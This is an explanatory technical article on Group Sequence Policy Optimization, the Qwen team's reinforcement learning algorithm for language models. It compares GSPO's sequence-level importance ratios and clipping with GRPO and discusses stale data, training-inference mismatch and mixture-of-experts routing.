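# Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), the Qwen team's reinforcement learning algorithm

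## How language models are trained with GRPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for large language models. Chujie Zheng and eleven colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team introduced it in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* on 24 July 2025. It changes one part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that a team at the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2024. GRPO corrects for out-of-date training data separately at every token, the word or word fragment that a model writes in one step. GSPO makes a single correction for the whole response, and it also discards whole responses, instead of individual tokens, when they are too out of date.

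### The training loop

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one token from that distribution. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $|y|$ its length in tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before it, and $\theta$ the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, is called the policy.

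Reinforcement learning starts after a model has learned to write by predicting existing text. The developers collect prompts whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The current model samples a group of responses to each prompt, a step known as the rollout. A verifier then gives each response a reward between 0 and 1, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. The training software adjusts the weights to make the better responses more probable and the worse ones less probable, and the loop repeats with the adjusted model.

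Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on this stage of training, writes the adjustment to the weights as a product of two factors. The first is the direction that makes a piece of text more likely. The second is a number, called the advantage, that measures how good the text was. The weights move in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Much of the difference between algorithms is in how they compute the advantage.

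### The advantage

GRPO measures a response against the others in its group. For a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ with rewards $r(x, y_i)$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r(x, y_i) - \text{mean}\big(r(x,y_1), \dots, r(x,y_G)\big)}{\text{std}\big(r(x,y_1), \dots, r(x,y_G)\big)}$$

Suppose a model answers a problem four times and earns the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. If only the first answer had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer would then get an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success has a larger effect on the weight update than a common one. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*,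 a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024, since updated), lists several later training recipes that filter out such groups.

Every token in a response receives the same advantage, because the verifier scores only the whole response. A wrong step in a solution that still reaches the correct answer therefore becomes more probable along with the rest.

GRPO descends from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed at OpenAI for simulated robots and Atari games and described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO trains a second neural network, the value model, alongside the policy. The value model predicts how much reward to expect from a given point onward, and the advantage of an action depends on how far the outcome departs from that prediction. GRPO instead samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward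 as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so training it requires much more memory and computation. It is also hard to train for text, since it has to be accurate at every token while the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

### Stale data and importance sampling

Generating the responses takes much of the time in each round, and long responses take the longest. To use the hardware efficiently, developers sample a large batch at once, split it into mini-batches and update the weights after each one. Zheng and colleagues used four mini-batches per batch in their GSPO experiments. The first update uses responses from the model being updated. By the second, the weights have changed but the responses still come from the old ones, and by the fourth the gap is usually wider.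 This gap between the policy that generated the responses and the policy being trained on them is called policy staleness. Some systems also keep generating text while training runs. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a follow-up by the Qwen team, that a single response can then contain text from several versions of the model.

The standard remedy is importance sampling, a way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another:

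$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\big[f(z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z)}\, f(z)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over samples $z$, and $f$ is the quantity being averaged. The fraction is the importance ratio. If the old policy chose a token 50% of the time and the new policy would choose it 60% of the time, each old sample of that token gets a weight of 1.2. If the token's probability fell from 50% to 40%, the weight would be 0.8. The equation holds on average, but any single weighted sample can be far off, and the Qwen team's argument against GRPO starts from this problem.

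In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tested how much correcting with importance ratios helps and when it fails. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on an arithmetic puzzle for 40 steps. With fresh responses at every step, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%. When all the responses came from the model's weights from before this training, accuracy fell to 0.2% without correction and reached 20.9% with importance ratios capped at 2. On the larger Qwen3-1.7B, importance sampling worked for the first ten steps. At step 11 the effective sample size, a measure of how many equally weighted samples the weighted ones are worth, dropped below half, and the model began to drift away from what fresh data would have produced. Forty steps on frozen data is a much harder test than four mini-batches, so these results show the method's limits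 more than its typical behaviour.

### The GRPO objective

Ratios that stray far from 1 signal data too stale to trust, and PPO limits their influence with a device called clipping, which GRPO took over. The quantity that GRPO maximizes, leaving aside a penalty described below, is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + J_2 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right]$$

where response $i$ contributes

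$$J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(w_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}\big(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

with the importance ratio of a single token, where $c_{i,t}$ is short for $x, y_{i,<t}$, the prompt and the response tokens before position $t$:

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})}$$

The outer average is over prompts and the groups of responses that the old policy $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ generated for them. Each of the $G$ responses in a group contributes one term $J_i$, and the sum over $t$ is over the tokens of that response. Dividing by $|y_i|$, the length of response $i$, gives long and short responses equal weight, so a token in a long response counts for less than one in a short response. The clip function raises any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon$ and lowers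 any ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Schulman and colleagues suggested $\varepsilon = 0.2$, which keeps the clipped ratio between 0.8 and 1.2.

Taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms makes the limit one-sided. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it works out as follows.

| Advantage of the response | Ratio of the token | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1.2 | None: the token is already much more probable than before |
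| Positive | Below 1.2 | The token becomes more probable |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | None: the token is already much less probable than before |
| Negative | Above 0.8 | The token becomes less probable, with a weight that has no upper limit |

In the first and third rows, the clipped term is constant, so small changes to the weights don't affect it and the token contributes no gradient. Other tokens in the same response may still contribute. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with and without such a limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit, which is worse than acting at random.

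The original GRPO objective also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The GSPO paper omits this term from its formulas for brevity, and several later training recipes don't include it at all.

GRPO hardly needed the ratio when it was first used, in *DeepSeekMath*. The team sampled 64 responses to each question and made only one update per batch, so the old and new policies were the same at that update, every ratio equaled 1 and nothing reached the clipping limits. The run raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Staleness became a problem when developers scaled the method up. The Qwen team trained its Qwen3 model family with GRPO before it published GSPO. Wang and colleagues describe large batches, many responses per prompt and updates on stale data in the reasoning stage of that training. The model's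 score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps.

GRPO was the main algorithm researchers tried to improve on in 2025, and they have since changed nearly every part of it, including the clipping range, the division by length and the scaling by the standard deviation. By July 2026 it was one of four algorithms compared in *Ring-Zero* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a newer method scored higher than both GRPO and GSPO on competition mathematics.

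### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary, or dense, language model uses all of its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has layers that contain many parallel sub-networks called experts. In each of these layers, a small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token through the few with the highest scores. The model can then have many weights while using only a fraction of them for any one token.

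The Qwen team started its GSPO experiments from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a typical mixture-of-experts model. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), it has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them per token. Each of its 48 layers has 128 experts, and the router picks eight of them for each token, which makes 384 choices across all layers. Experts that are not picked do not run. If the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts in a layer have almost equal scores, a tiny change can swap them, and the token then runs through different weights from that layer on.

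In a mixture-of-experts model, an update that barely changes the weights can still change which experts process a token, and therefore the token's probability. This complicates importance ratios. The Qwen team previously worked around the problem with Routing Replay, which forced the model to reuse its old expert choices during the update.

### The training-inference discrepancy

In practice, the old policy has two sets of probabilities, because developers sample responses with one program and compute updates with another. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates text quickly, and a training engine such as Megatron or FSDP computes gradients. Both engines load the same weights and would assign the same probability to every token if their arithmetic were exact.

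However, computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the rounding. The two engines use different low-level routines, which add in different orders. Even a single engine can give different results for the same text, because the number of requests it processes at once can change how it divides up the work. The resulting difference between the two engines' probabilities is called the training-inference discrepancy. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) examines it in one sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote about a competition problem, "The problem states that there exist real numbers". Most tokens had nearly identical probabilities in both engines, but in place of "that", the training engine's most probable continuation was a colon and a line break. In a longer run with Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference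 stayed small, but for a few tokens the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

MoE models make this worse, since a rounding difference can make the router choose a different expert. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw token scores from the two engines. For a dense model, the differences were small and bounded, as expected from rounding. For an MoE model, most were just as small, but a minority were very large, and these grew larger as the engines picked different experts in more layers.

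The discrepancy and policy staleness multiply. The Zheng, Lin and colleagues paper writes $\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ for the old policy as the inference engine computes it and splits the full ratio for a token into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}}_{\text{training-inference discrepancy}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}}_{\text{policy staleness}}$$

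Li and colleagues found that the discrepancy stays roughly constant during training, whereas staleness grows with every update until the sampling program receives new weights.

Developers must choose which engine's old-policy probabilities go in the denominator of the GRPO ratio. Many recompute them with the training engine, which leaves only the staleness factor in the ratio and the discrepancy uncorrected. Others use the inference engine's probabilities, so the ratio includes both. The zero-mismatch study tested both options on Qwen3-1.7B and compared them with a purpose-built sampling program whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. With matching probabilities, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With recomputed probabilities, it fell to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. With the inference engine's probabilities,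 it fell to about 0.4 but did not collapse further. Qwen3-1.7B is a dense model, so rounding differences were enough to ruin training without changing which experts were active.

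## How GSPO weights and clips whole responses

GSPO keeps GRPO's training loop and advantages but replaces the token ratios with one average ratio per response. Zheng and colleagues justify the change with an argument about importance sampling that is only partly right.

### The argument against token-level ratios

Importance sampling is right only on average over many samples, but GRPO has just one token from the old policy's distribution at each position in a response. Zheng and colleagues argue that a single token can't correct the mismatch between two distributions, so the token's importance ratio just adds noise to the gradient. They say this noise builds up over long responses and clipping makes it worse, which can eventually cause the model to collapse. They call GRPO's objective "ill-posed" for this reason. They propose that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward,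 so the correction should apply to the whole response because that is what the verifier scores.

The objection about single samples is weaker than it sounds, because a single draw gives a noisy but unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. Suppose that at some position the old policy picks either of two tokens with a probability of 50%, and the new policy prefers the first by 60% to 40%. Half the time the draw gives the first token, with a weight of 1.2, and half the time it gives the second, with a weight of 0.8. On average the first token counts for 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and the second for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which are the new policy's probabilities. Averaging over all the tokens and responses in a batch reduces the noise. The objection would also apply to GSPO, since a group of 16 or 64 responses is a tiny sample of everything the model could have written.

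GRPO's ratios are biased, but for a different reason. A token's ratio compares the two policies at one position, given the text so far. It ignores how likely the new policy would have been to write that text. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* shows that accounting for this requires multiplying the ratios of all tokens up to and including that position. GRPO keeps only the last ratio in that product, which makes its weights biased but keeps their variance low.

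The exact importance weight for a complete response is the product of its token ratios, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid x)$. This weight follows the principle of matching units, but it is unusable for long responses. If the token ratios are independent and each has variance $\delta$, the product over $n$ tokens has variance $(1+\delta)^n - 1$. With $\delta = 0.001$, the variance is 1.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for 10,000 tokens, so a handful of responses would dominate every update.

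Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team also defend token-level ratios in their December 2025 follow-up. They describe the token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one, accurate when the two policies are close.

### The ratio and the objective

GSPO tames the product by taking a root of it. The ratio for response $i$ is

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\log w_{i,t}\right)$$

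This is the geometric mean of the token ratios $w_{i,t}$, which is the product of the ratios raised to the power of one over the number of tokens. Software computes it by averaging their logarithms, as in the right-hand form. Liu (2025) points out in *Rethinking GSPO* that the result also equals the old policy's perplexity on the response divided by the new policy's. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so a ratio above 1 means that the new policy predicts the response better than the old one.

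Zheng and colleagues normalize the ratio by length because otherwise changes in the likelihoods of a few tokens could sharply change the ratio of a whole response, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

The cost is that $s_i$ is no longer an importance weight. Take a response of 10,000 tokens with $s_i = 1.0004$. The new policy is $1.0004^{10{,}000} \approx 55$ times as likely to write it as the old one was, so importance sampling would give it a weight of 55. GSPO gives it 1.0004. A 1,000-token response with the same $s_i$ should have a weight of about 1.5, and GSPO gives it 1.0004 as well. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VESPO*, work out which distribution such weights correct towards. It is proportional to

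$$\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid x)^{1-1/|y|}\;\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

For a response of 1,000 tokens, the exponent on the new policy is 0.001. As responses get longer, this blend gets closer to the old policy, and GSPO corrects less for the difference between the two policies. GSPO therefore replaces one biased weight with another, so it has to be justified by how it behaves in training.

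The objective has the same outer average as GRPO's. Only the contribution of each response differs:

$$J_i = \min\Big(s_i(\theta)\,\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}\big(s_i(\theta),\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

GSPO's objective takes one minimum per response, whereas GRPO's takes a separate minimum for each token and sums them. Clipping in GSPO therefore removes either the whole response from the gradient or none of it.

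The gradients make the comparison easier. For responses and tokens that clipping leaves in, they are

$$\nabla_\theta J_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{\hat{A}_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t w_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

$$\nabla_\theta J_i^{\text{GSPO}} = \frac{\hat{A}_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t s_i(\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the model's parameters to make a token more probable. Both algorithms add up these directions over the response, multiply by the advantage and divide by the length. (In GSPO the division comes from the exponent $1/|y_i|$, which becomes a factor after differentiation.) They differ only in that GRPO multiplies each token's direction by that token's own ratio, while GSPO multiplies all of them by the same number. Zheng and colleagues attribute GRPO's instability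 to these unequal weights, whose effects they say can accumulate unpredictably during training.

On the first mini-batch of each batch, the policy hasn't changed since it generated the responses, so every $w_{i,t}$ and every $s_i$ equals 1 and the GRPO and GSPO gradients are identical. If the old probabilities come from the inference engine, however, rounding moves the ratios away from 1 even on this first mini-batch. With only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the two algorithms would produce the same training run. With four mini-batches per batch, the updates can differ from the second one on.

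### Three worked cases

In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues set GSPO's clipping limits to 0.9997 and 1.0004. For GRPO they used 0.8 and 1.27, after tuning these values for a fair comparison. GSPO's range is much narrower because a ratio averaged over thousands of tokens varies far less than the ratio for a single token. For the full probability of a response, GSPO's limits correspond to ratios of 0.74 and 1.49 at 1,000 tokens, and 0.05 and 55 at 10,000 tokens.

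The table applies both rules to a 1,000-token response in which all but a few tokens have a ratio of exactly 1.

| Advantage | Changed tokens | GRPO | $s_i$ | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | One, with ratio 1.4 | Drops that token and keeps 999 | 1.00034 | Keeps the whole response |
| Positive | Ten, with ratio 1.5 | Drops those ten and keeps 990 | 1.0041 | Drops the whole response |
| Negative | One, with ratio 5 | Keeps everything and gives that token a weight of 5 | 1.0016 | Keeps everything and gives every token a weight of 1.0016 |

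In the first case, the logarithm of 1.4 is 0.336. Dividing by 1,000 tokens gives 0.000336, and the exponential of that is 1.00034, just inside the limit. If that one token's ratio had been 1.5, $s_i$ would have been 1.00041 and GSPO would have dropped all 1,000 tokens. In real training, most tokens move a little, and increases and decreases partly cancel. A response then often exceeds the limit because its tokens drift slightly in one direction. If every token had a ratio of 1.0005, GSPO would drop the whole response, even though GRPO would clip none of its tokens.

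In the second case, ten tokens each became 1.5 times as probable, which makes the whole response $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ times as probable as before. Dropping the response also discards the 990 tokens whose probabilities had not changed, but this is reasonable if the aim is to stop reinforcing a response that has already become much more likely. GRPO would keep raising the probability of those 990 tokens.

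In the third case, the advantage is negative and GRPO's clipping sets no upper limit on a token's weight. A token that has become five times as probable gets five times the weight of a token whose probability hasn't changed. *ReSPO* (Chen, Ban and Hsieh, 2026) describes a corresponding problem for good responses. If a token in a correct solution has fallen to 1% of its old probability, GRPO gives it a hundredth of the normal weight, although this is the token whose probability most needs to rise.

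Chen and colleagues argue that GSPO has both problems too, because it multiplies the gradient by a ratio and leaves the upper side open for negative advantages. The formula does have these features, but averaging over tokens makes their effect very small. If one token in a 1,000-token response falls to 1% of its old probability, it lowers $s_i$ to 0.9954, and GSPO applies that weight to every token in the response. For a GSPO weight to reach 5, the tokens of a response would have to become five times as probable on average.

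A fixed clipping range also treats short and long responses differently. If the tokens' log-ratios were independent random noise, the variance of their average would fall in proportion to the length, so long responses would cross the limits less often than short ones. Liu measured the effect while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with GSPO, at an average length of 817 tokens. The variance of the log-ratio was about $8.1 \times 10^{-4}$ for tokens and $6.8 \times 10^{-6}$ for responses, a reduction of about 120 times rather than the roughly 817 times expected from independent tokens. Liu attributes the shortfall mainly to correlations between tokens, which tend to drift together in a way that averaging doesn't remove.

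### How much GSPO discards

In Zheng and colleagues' main comparison, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, and changing the clipping ranges did not remove the gap. GSPO still learned faster for the same computation and number of prompts, which they call counter-intuitive because it used less of its data. They take this as further evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy and use samples inefficiently, while whole responses give a more reliable signal.

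Much of the difference in the count comes from the clipping rules. GRPO removes only individual tokens whose probability has changed by a fifth or more. When GSPO removes a response, every token in it counts as clipped, including the thousands whose probability barely changed. The number of clipped tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much useful information each algorithm discards. The comparison also can't show why GSPO learned faster, because the two algorithms differ in how they weight tokens as well as in what they clip.

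More clipping is not helpful in itself. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, found that GRPO learned much more slowly on staler data, where a larger share of tokens was clipped. In several of their tests, a GRPO-like method without importance weights learned faster and remained stable when they widened the clipping range from 0.2 on both sides to 0.6 below and 2.0 above.

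In Liu's run, which used the Qwen team's narrow clipping range, GSPO clipped 9.5% of responses on average and never more than 17.2%. Training was stable, which Liu attributes more to the averaging in the ratio than to the clipping. But there was no comparable run without clipping, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

### GSPO without the importance weight

Yao and colleagues, most of whom work in another part of Alibaba, tried to separate the effect of the weight $s_i$ from that of clipping by removing the weight. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems with two versions of GSPO. One was ordinary GSPO, except that it did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation. The other left $s_i$ out of the gradient and used it only to decide which responses to clip. Both sampled 16 responses per prompt and updated the sampling model only every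 eight steps, so the data could be up to seven updates old. The clipping limits were 0.0006 below 1 and 0.0008 above it, twice as wide as the Qwen team's. The two learning curves "mostly overlap".

This is unsurprising because the weights are so close to 1. With a positive advantage, a response that survives clipping has a weight of at most 1.0008, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate for that response by 0.08%. Clipping doesn't limit weights in the other direction, so a good response that has become less probable can have a weight well below 0.9994, and a bad one that has become more probable can have a weight above 1.0008. In practice, these weights also stay close to 1. Liu measured a standard deviation of about 0.0026 for $\log s_i$, or roughly a quarter of a percent.

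So GSPO uses the importance ratio mainly to measure how stale each response is and decide which ones to train on. The ratio has little effect as a weight, which weakens the original justification for the algorithm. Zheng and colleagues present GSPO as a proper application of importance sampling, but it seems to train just as well without the reweighting that defines importance sampling. The test doesn't address their complaint about unequal token weights, because both versions treat all tokens in a response alike.

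Yao and colleagues call the test preliminary, and it covers one model and one dataset. They also did not run GSPO without clipping. Their view that clipping matters more than the importance weights comes from more extensive tests of GRPO, including one in which they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school word problems. Removing the importance weights again made almost no difference, but training collapsed when they removed the clipping as well. This is some evidence against the claim that noisy token ratios cause GRPO to fail, since training went no better without them. But the model was small and dense and the problems were easy, whereas the Qwen team's argument is mainly about large models that write long responses.

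### Separate advantages for each token

Ordinary GSPO has room for only one advantage per response. This is a limitation when a model works in several turns, for instance by calling a tool, reading the result and continuing, because a developer may want to reward one turn and penalize another. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a variant named GSPO-token, which restores the sum over tokens:

$$J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \min\Big(s_{i,t}(\theta)\,\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \text{clip}\big(s_{i,t}(\theta),\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\Big)$$

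$$s_{i,t}(\theta) = \text{sg}\big[s_i(\theta)\big]\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\text{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\big]}$$

The operator $\text{sg}$, for "stop gradient", keeps a quantity's current value but treats it as a constant in the gradient calculation. The numerator and denominator of the fraction have the same value, so the fraction equals 1 and $s_{i,t}$ equals $s_i$. Only the numerator is differentiated, and its gradient points in the direction that makes token $t$ more probable. GSPO-token can multiply this gradient by the token's own advantage $\hat{A}_{i,t}$. If all tokens in a response have the same advantage, GSPO-token has the same objective value, clipping condition and gradient as GSPO.

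When a response contains tokens with both positive and negative advantages, clipping can remove only some of them from the update. For example, if $s_i$ is 1.001, above the upper limit of 1.0004, the tokens with positive advantages are removed, while those with negative advantages remain and become less probable. All the tokens still share one ratio, an average over the whole response. Some later variants by other researchers compute the ratio over smaller units.

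## Whether GSPO keeps mixture-of-experts training stable

The main practical claim for GSPO is that it trains mixture-of-experts models stably without Routing Replay. In experiments since July 2025, GSPO has trained such models without trouble in some cases, but training has collapsed in others, including one experiment by the Qwen team.

### Experts that change during training

Zheng and colleagues compared which experts Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base used for the same response before and after a single update. Roughly 10% of them changed, or about 38 of the model's 384 expert choices per token. They call this expert-activation volatility and report that it is more prominent in deeper models.

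These changes make token ratios fluctuate, and the Qwen team found that this could keep GRPO from converging on MoE models. The team often could not recover a collapsed GRPO run, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the clipping range, the response length or the prompts.

The inference and training engines can also choose different experts for the same token, even when their weights are identical. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one engine, then ran the same text through the other. For 94% of tokens, at least one layer used a different expert. But only about six choices changed per token on average, so by these figures a single update changes about six times as many experts as switching engines does. Digits and mathematical symbols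 had the most changed choices.

### Routing Replay

The Qwen team's earlier remedy was to hold the experts fixed while the weights changed:

1. The inference engine writes the responses.
2. The training engine runs them through the old policy to compute the old probabilities, and records which experts each layer used for each token.
3. At every update, the training engine runs the responses through the new policy but forces each token through the recorded experts.
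4. The ratio now compares two versions of the same sub-network, and only the recorded experts receive gradients.
5. For the next batch, the model chooses its experts freely again.

Ma and colleagues moved the recording to the first step. Their version, Rollout Routing Replay, stores the experts that the inference engine used and makes the model use the same ones in the second and third steps. The current router still decides how much each chosen expert contributes, so it keeps learning. In their December 2025 follow-up, Zheng and colleagues call the original method R2 and the newer one R3.

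| | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the recorded experts | Training engine | Inference engine |
| Routing differences it removes | Those from policy staleness | Those from staleness and from the change of engine |
| First update on a batch | Same experts as without replay | Some experts differ |
| Only one update per batch | No effect | Still has an effect |

In July, Zheng and colleagues objected that replay takes extra memory and communication and can limit the model's actual capacity. The overhead was small in Ma and colleagues' measurements. Recording which experts were used takes 768 bytes per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and R3 slowed training by about 3%.

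The complaint about capacity is more serious. Replay trains the model with experts that its current router might not choose, but the finished model will use its own router. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this biases the gradient, because an expert that the current router would select for a token gets no direct gradient from that token if the expert is missing from the record. *PR2* (2026) raises a similar concern about experts that would become active after later router updates.

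### Why a whole-response ratio might be enough

Zheng and colleagues argue that GSPO doesn't need Routing Replay because it depends only on the likelihood of the whole response. They reason that an MoE model remains a competent language model when some of its experts change, so this likelihood should not fluctuate drastically even if individual token probabilities do. In a blog post, Qwen described the result as "completely eliminating the dependency on Routing Replay".

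Averaging across tokens helps when their changes cancel. If half the tokens in a response have a ratio of 1.25 and the other half 0.8, GRPO weights them unequally, while GSPO's ratio for the response is exactly 1. But GSPO's clipping limits are only a few ten-thousandths from 1, so even a slight shift in the same direction across tokens can push the response ratio past them. Zheng and colleagues did not publish measurements of how much routing changes move this ratio.

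The argument also covers only the ratio. Changes in routing also alter which experts receive gradients, and GSPO does not address that. Jin and colleagues point out that two different sets of experts can in principle give a token the same probability while sending its gradient to different weights. No ratio of token or response probabilities would reflect that difference. They did not test GSPO. Their own method compares expert usage directly and drops the 8% of responses where it differs most between the two engines.

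### The July 2025 runs

Zheng and colleagues started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base after fine-tuning it on example responses (a cold start). They split each batch into four mini-batches and tracked the training reward and three benchmarks: AIME 2024, the LiveCodeBench programming tests, and a rating on the competitive programming site CodeForces. They used Routing Replay only for GRPO, not for GSPO.

Training with GSPO was stable throughout and produced higher scores than GRPO with the same amount of compute. The model kept improving as the team added compute, updated the prompts and allowed longer responses. In a separate comparison, GRPO converged normally with Routing Replay but not without it.

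These runs show that GSPO can work without replay, but they all started from one model, and the paper gives the results as curves without a table of scores. The team also did not run GSPO with replay. If replay limits a model's performance, as the team suspected, some of GSPO's lead could come from dropping replay rather than from the response-level ratio.

### Using the inference engine's probabilities

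As a second simplification, Zheng and colleagues suggested taking the old probabilities directly from the inference engine instead of recomputing them with the training engine, but they did not test this. They reasoned that GSPO uses only whole-response likelihoods, which "intuitively" tolerate differences between the engines better. The change would be most useful when responses span several turns or several versions of the model.

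Ma and colleagues' measurements suggest that putting the inference engine's probabilities in the denominator of GSPO's ratio would not work with the July clipping limits. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they estimated the KL divergence between the inference and training engines at about 0.0015 per token, which is how much higher the log probability of a sampled token is, on average, in the inference engine. Because this difference is positive on average, averaging over a response does not remove it. GSPO's ratio would therefore average about 0.9985 before any update, well below the lower limit of 0.9997, and GSPO would discard most of the wrong responses from the first mini-batch on. Wider or shifted limits might solve this, but they would need testing.

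### The collapse in the SAPO paper

Four months after the GSPO paper, the Qwen team published a replacement, SAPO, in *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). Nine of its ten authors had also written the GSPO paper. The team again fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with four mini-batches per batch and kept the GSPO paper's settings for GSPO and GRPO. This time they trained on mathematics and tested on three sets of competition problems. GSPO without replay and GRPO with R2 both collapsed early. SAPO remained stable without replay and reached higher scores.

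Gao and colleagues don't explain why GSPO failed under settings that had worked in July. The prompts were different, and the fine-tuned starting model may have been too. Because GRPO collapsed even with R2, changes in expert routing between updates can't be the whole explanation.

Their case against GSPO is that a few tokens with large ratios can push a response over the limit, and GSPO then discards the useful gradients from all the others. SAPO goes back to token ratios but replaces the cutoff with a gradual one. It multiplies the usual gradient of a token with ratio $w$ by

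$$g(w) = 4p(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(w-1)}}$$

This gate equals 1 when $w = 1$ and falls smoothly towards zero as the ratio grows. The temperature $\tau$ controls how fast it falls. Gao and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1.0 for tokens with positive advantages and 1.05 for those with negative ones. They consider negative updates more likely to destabilize training because penalizing a token raises the scores of many others in the vocabulary, most of them unsuitable. In their tests, training was least stable when the temperature for negative advantages was lower than the one for positive advantages.

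In the earlier example, GSPO drops a good 1,000-token response because ten tokens have a ratio of 1.5. SAPO keeps the whole response and gives those ten tokens a weight of 1.41, the ratio of 1.5 times a gate of 0.94. It reduces weights sharply only when ratios are extreme. A token in a bad response with a ratio of 5 gets a weight of 0.29, where GRPO would give it 5.

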